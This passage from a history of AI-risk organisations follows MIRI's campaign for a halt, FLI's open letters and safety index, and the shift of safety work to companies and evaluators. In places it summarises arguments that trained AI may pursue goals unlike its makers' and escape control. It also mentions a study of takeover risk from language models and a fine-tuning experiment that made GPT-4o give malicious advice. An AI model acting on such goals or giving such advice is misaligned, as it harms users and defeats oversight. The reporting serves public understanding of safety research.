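Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and became its director of research, according to the *Media resources and contact information* on his website. Toby Ord moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, FHI's original funder. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Sweden. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safer AI, and Eric Drexler continued to write on AI strategy.

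The subjects that moved out of FHI before it closed did best. The Centre for the Governance of AI became a leading institute in its field. Piers Millett, the first member of the biosecurity group, went on to run a new organisation that the Nuclear Threat Initiative had set up to prevent the misuse of biotechnology. Robert Long, who had led FHI's late work on whether AI systems might be conscious, now runs Eleos AI, a small non-profit that studies that question. FHI had always meant to hand subjects on once they could be sustained elsewhere. The freeze forced it to do so sooner than it wanted, and Oxford was left without a place for new subjects that no department would take on.

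### MIRI's campaign for a halt

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that their main technical projects were not working. Over the next three years language models became far more capable, and nobody could explain in detail how they produced their answers. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication now took priority over research.

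Bourgon reasoned that further AI development would lead by default to human extinction, and that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI therefore wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until researchers understood such systems much better and could protect them from misuse. In 2014 MIRI had left most public argument to FHI, CSER and FLI to concentrate on mathematics, but now its own public argument was the most extreme of the four.

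Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Much of the argument follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but they base it on the way companies now make AI:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals. They repeatedly adjust billions of numbers so that the system's answers score better, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers.
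2. A system can do well in training with goals that differ from its makers'. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. They acquired a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and then invented sweeteners that supply none.
3. The difference becomes visible only when the system has new options, as people did once they had chemistry. A superintelligence would have far more options than anything its makers had tested.
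4. Few goals are best served by keeping humans alive, and people would have no second attempt after a system that could defeat them had escaped their control.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, objected mainly to the comparison with evolution. Developers, unlike natural selection, have aims and can plan ahead, choose the training material, test each version and train it again if they dislike the results. He also thought that a system with somewhat different goals from its makers' would not necessarily aim to take over the world. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, which published Ough's article, argued in a review for the magazine that the book depends on a sudden jump to superintelligence but does little to show that one will happen. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of systems too weak to kill everybody.

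Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, because only a strong system has a real chance of succeeding if it turns on its makers. This is a good reason not to be confident that the lessons will carry over, but it doesn't justify the book's title, which assumes that they won't. The book makes a strong case that nobody can currently guarantee a superintelligence's goals, but extinction is nearly certain only if every later step in the argument also holds. The case for a halt doesn't depend on near-certainty, since someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten could reasonably support one too.

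At the start of 2026, MIRI was proposing a draft treaty that its governance researchers had published the previous November. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Inspectors would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it in a registered building.

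GCRI's treaty proposal of 2012 had no good way to find a forbidden program, which anyone can copy. MIRI's draft avoids much of this difficulty by controlling chips instead. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation, so a limit that is safe one year might not be a few years later. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient methods. That restriction would be much harder to enforce and would require governments to police ideas that fit on a few pages. The draft would also need rival powers to accept inspections of an industry they consider vital to their security.

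### FLI's letters, grades and allies

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Max Tegmark replied that FLI had discovered the newspaper's views while checking the application and had immediately withdrawn the offer. In March FLI published the open letter it is now best known for. It called for AI companies to agree on a verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

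No major company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had predicted this, and four months later he announced an AI company of his own. Yoshua Bengio explicitly supported the pause, whereas the psychologist Gary Marcus signed mainly because he feared AI-generated propaganda. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Other critics thought it focused on the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell all attacked the letter, which cited a paper they had written with a colleague on the dangers of language models. Mitchell said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given, and that ignoring harms already happening was a privilege some people did not have.

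A six-month pause would have done little by itself to make a superintelligence safe, since MIRI had worked on the problem for two decades without solving it. The letter was more successful as publicity. That October Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give its views on regulation to a group of senators. FLI also campaigned for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 as well as AI built for particular uses, and the final law covers both.

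FLI began publishing an AI Safety Index in December 2024. Its staff collect evidence about each company's policies and practices, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep AI at or above human level under control. The grades make companies easy to compare and give the worst performers a reason to improve. However, the panel relies largely on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a good plan that it doesn't follow.

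In October 2025 FLI demanded much more than a pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Frank Wilczek signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. In a poll released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The poll shows dislike of haste more clearly than support for a ban, because few people will object to waiting until something is safe, and the pollsters did not ask what people would give up to have a ban.

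FLI widened the coalition in March 2026 with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its demands include a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe, compulsory testing of consumer AI products before release, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. It also addresses concerns that the institutes of 2014 rarely discussed, such as the concentration of power and the loss of human relationships. Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. By September more than a million people had signed it, compared with about 8,600 who signed FLI's 2015 letter in its first year.

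FLI had changed a lot between the two letters. In 2015 it left superintelligence out so that computer scientists would sign, and asked only for research. In 2026 it made a ban on superintelligence one of its main demands, and sought teachers, churches and politicians as allies. A million signatures show that concern is widespread, but not which parts of a long declaration each person cares about. Someone who signed because of a child's attachment to a chatbot may have no opinion on extinction. FLI was also working on the problem of attachment to chatbots. In the same month Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

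### CSER, GCRI and the Global Challenges Foundation

CSER stayed at Cambridge, where in 2023 the university brought it together with the Leverhulme Centre and a third centre in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, and Matthew Connelly, an American historian, became CSER's director. It still worked on a broad range of subjects, including AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change, volcanoes and the collapse of past societies. It had helped to set up a group for future generations in the British Parliament and had advised members of the Biological Weapons Convention on new techniques. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its first manager, now leads a programme on AI at the Leverhulme Centre.

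CSER's survival weakens the idea that old universities cannot house this kind of research. CSER had eminent Cambridge professors among its founders, studied a wider range of conventional subjects than FHI, and let its AI work grow partly in a separate centre with its own funding. FHI depended much more on one director and, in its last years, one donor. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

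GCRI remained a small think tank under Seth Baum. Its other founder, Tony Barrett, had gone on to work on AI risk management standards at the University of California, Berkeley. Baum continued GCRI's habit of examining the evidence for frightening scenarios. His 2024 paper *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* compared what language models could do with the abilities that earlier theorists had thought an AI would need to seize control, such as strategic planning, hacking and manipulating people. He concluded that the models of the time fell well short, and that stronger restrictions might not be justified unless warning signs appeared.

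Baum's method is more useful than his conclusion, which applied to models of roughly GPT-4's generation and needs checking whenever a much more capable model appears. Baum would wait for warning signs, in sharp contrast to MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the first clear sign may come too late. Both positions depend on how gradually dangerous abilities develop. Hanson and Bostrom disagreed about the same question when considering a fast takeoff.

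The Global Challenges Foundation continued to work mainly on world governance. After Pamlin and Armstrong's report, it had offered $5 million in prizes for better ways to manage global risks, and it still published outside experts' surveys of catastrophic risks. These regularly covered AI, especially its use in military decisions, a subject closer to the foundation's interest in relations between states than the design of safe AI.

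### The older organisations and a renamed funder

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. It had stood at five minutes in 2014 and at 89 seconds in 2025. The board now names AI as a danger, both in itself and because armed forces might rely on it in a nuclear crisis. Nobody could say how much risk a change of four seconds represents, although measuring in seconds makes the Clock look more exact.

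The Foresight Institute moved furthest towards the newer groups. It kept its interest in nanotechnology but also gave grants for AI safety, including work on computer security and on how multiple AI systems might cooperate safely. IEET continued as a forum under James Hughes and renamed its journal to emphasise ethics and technology instead of human evolution. The Lifeboat Foundation still published articles and listed its advisers, but still produced little that other researchers used. When Jeff Skoll's fund closed, its pandemic programme became a separate organisation, Ending Pandemics, which helped countries detect outbreaks sooner.

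Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It wanted to advise other rich donors as well as Good Ventures, the foundation that had supplied most of its money. This could eventually reduce the dependence on one fortune, which Cremer and Kemp had criticised, but not the dependence on one group of advisers. A few months earlier it had closed a small team that compared catastrophic risks to decide where money would do the most good, and most of its staff moved to other parts of the organisation.

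### Work that passed to companies, governments and evaluators

AI companies now do much of the technical research on making AI safe. Jan Leike's career shows how this happened. After a period at FHI, he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train nearly every major chatbot. He went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. This makes systems more helpful and easier to sell, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for it.

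No university or charity could match the companies' computers or their access to unreleased models. But a company that studies the dangers of its own product has a stake in the results and can decide which to publish. MIRI's researchers in 2014 had nothing to sell, but they also had almost no systems to experiment on. Some independent groups later ran experiments on the companies' models. Owain Evans, who had created a widely used test of truthfulness with two young colleagues while he was at FHI, later led a team that trained GPT-4o on flawed computer code and found that it then gave malicious advice. The team needed only the training service that OpenAI offers to its customers.

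Governments took over part of the testing. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after giving its predecessor, a task force, £100 million. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons or break into computers. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers shifted its focus further towards crime and national security. The United States founded a similar body and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. In 2014 FHI had hoped that officials would read a short report on unprecedented technologies, whereas officials now employ their own specialists, although their priorities can change with the government.

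Independent evaluators do similar work outside government. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures whether AI systems can carry out long tasks without help, and Apollo Research looks for deception. In 2011 Jaan Tallinn suggested "tripwires" that would stop a system when it behaved unexpectedly. There was nothing suitable to attach them to then, but evaluators now provide something close to the measurements they would need. The evaluators' main weakness is that they usually depend on companies for access to models before release, and a company that dislikes the results can make access harder next time.

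Forecasting and governance also have specialist organisations, including Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. No institution of similar size has taken over the work of comparing different risks, which FHI and GCRI both did. FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and Open Philanthropy's comparison team no longer exist. CSER and GCRI continue, but far more people now study AI than study whether it deserves so much of the attention. The specialists have no particular reason to ask that question, and donors who want an answer have fewer places to look than in 2019.

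### Staff and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the most detailed count of people working on AI safety. It lists organisations in the field and estimates that they had about 1,100 full-time staff in total, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in subjects such as governance and advocacy. In 2014 the equivalent number was a few dozen at most. The estimate is probably too low for late 2026, because the field was growing quickly. It also depends on what counts as safety work, since many employees of AI companies and universities do some work on safety and call it something else.

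Philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 is estimated at a little over $100 million, about twice the estimate for 2020 and roughly 70 times what the institutes spent on advanced AI in 2014. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single competition, more than the institutes' budgets for that whole earlier period and four times Musk's gift to FLI. The 2024 total leaves out government institutes and the companies' own teams, which may well spend more than all the donors together. Most companies do not publish a separate figure for safety, so outsiders cannot calculate the full amount.
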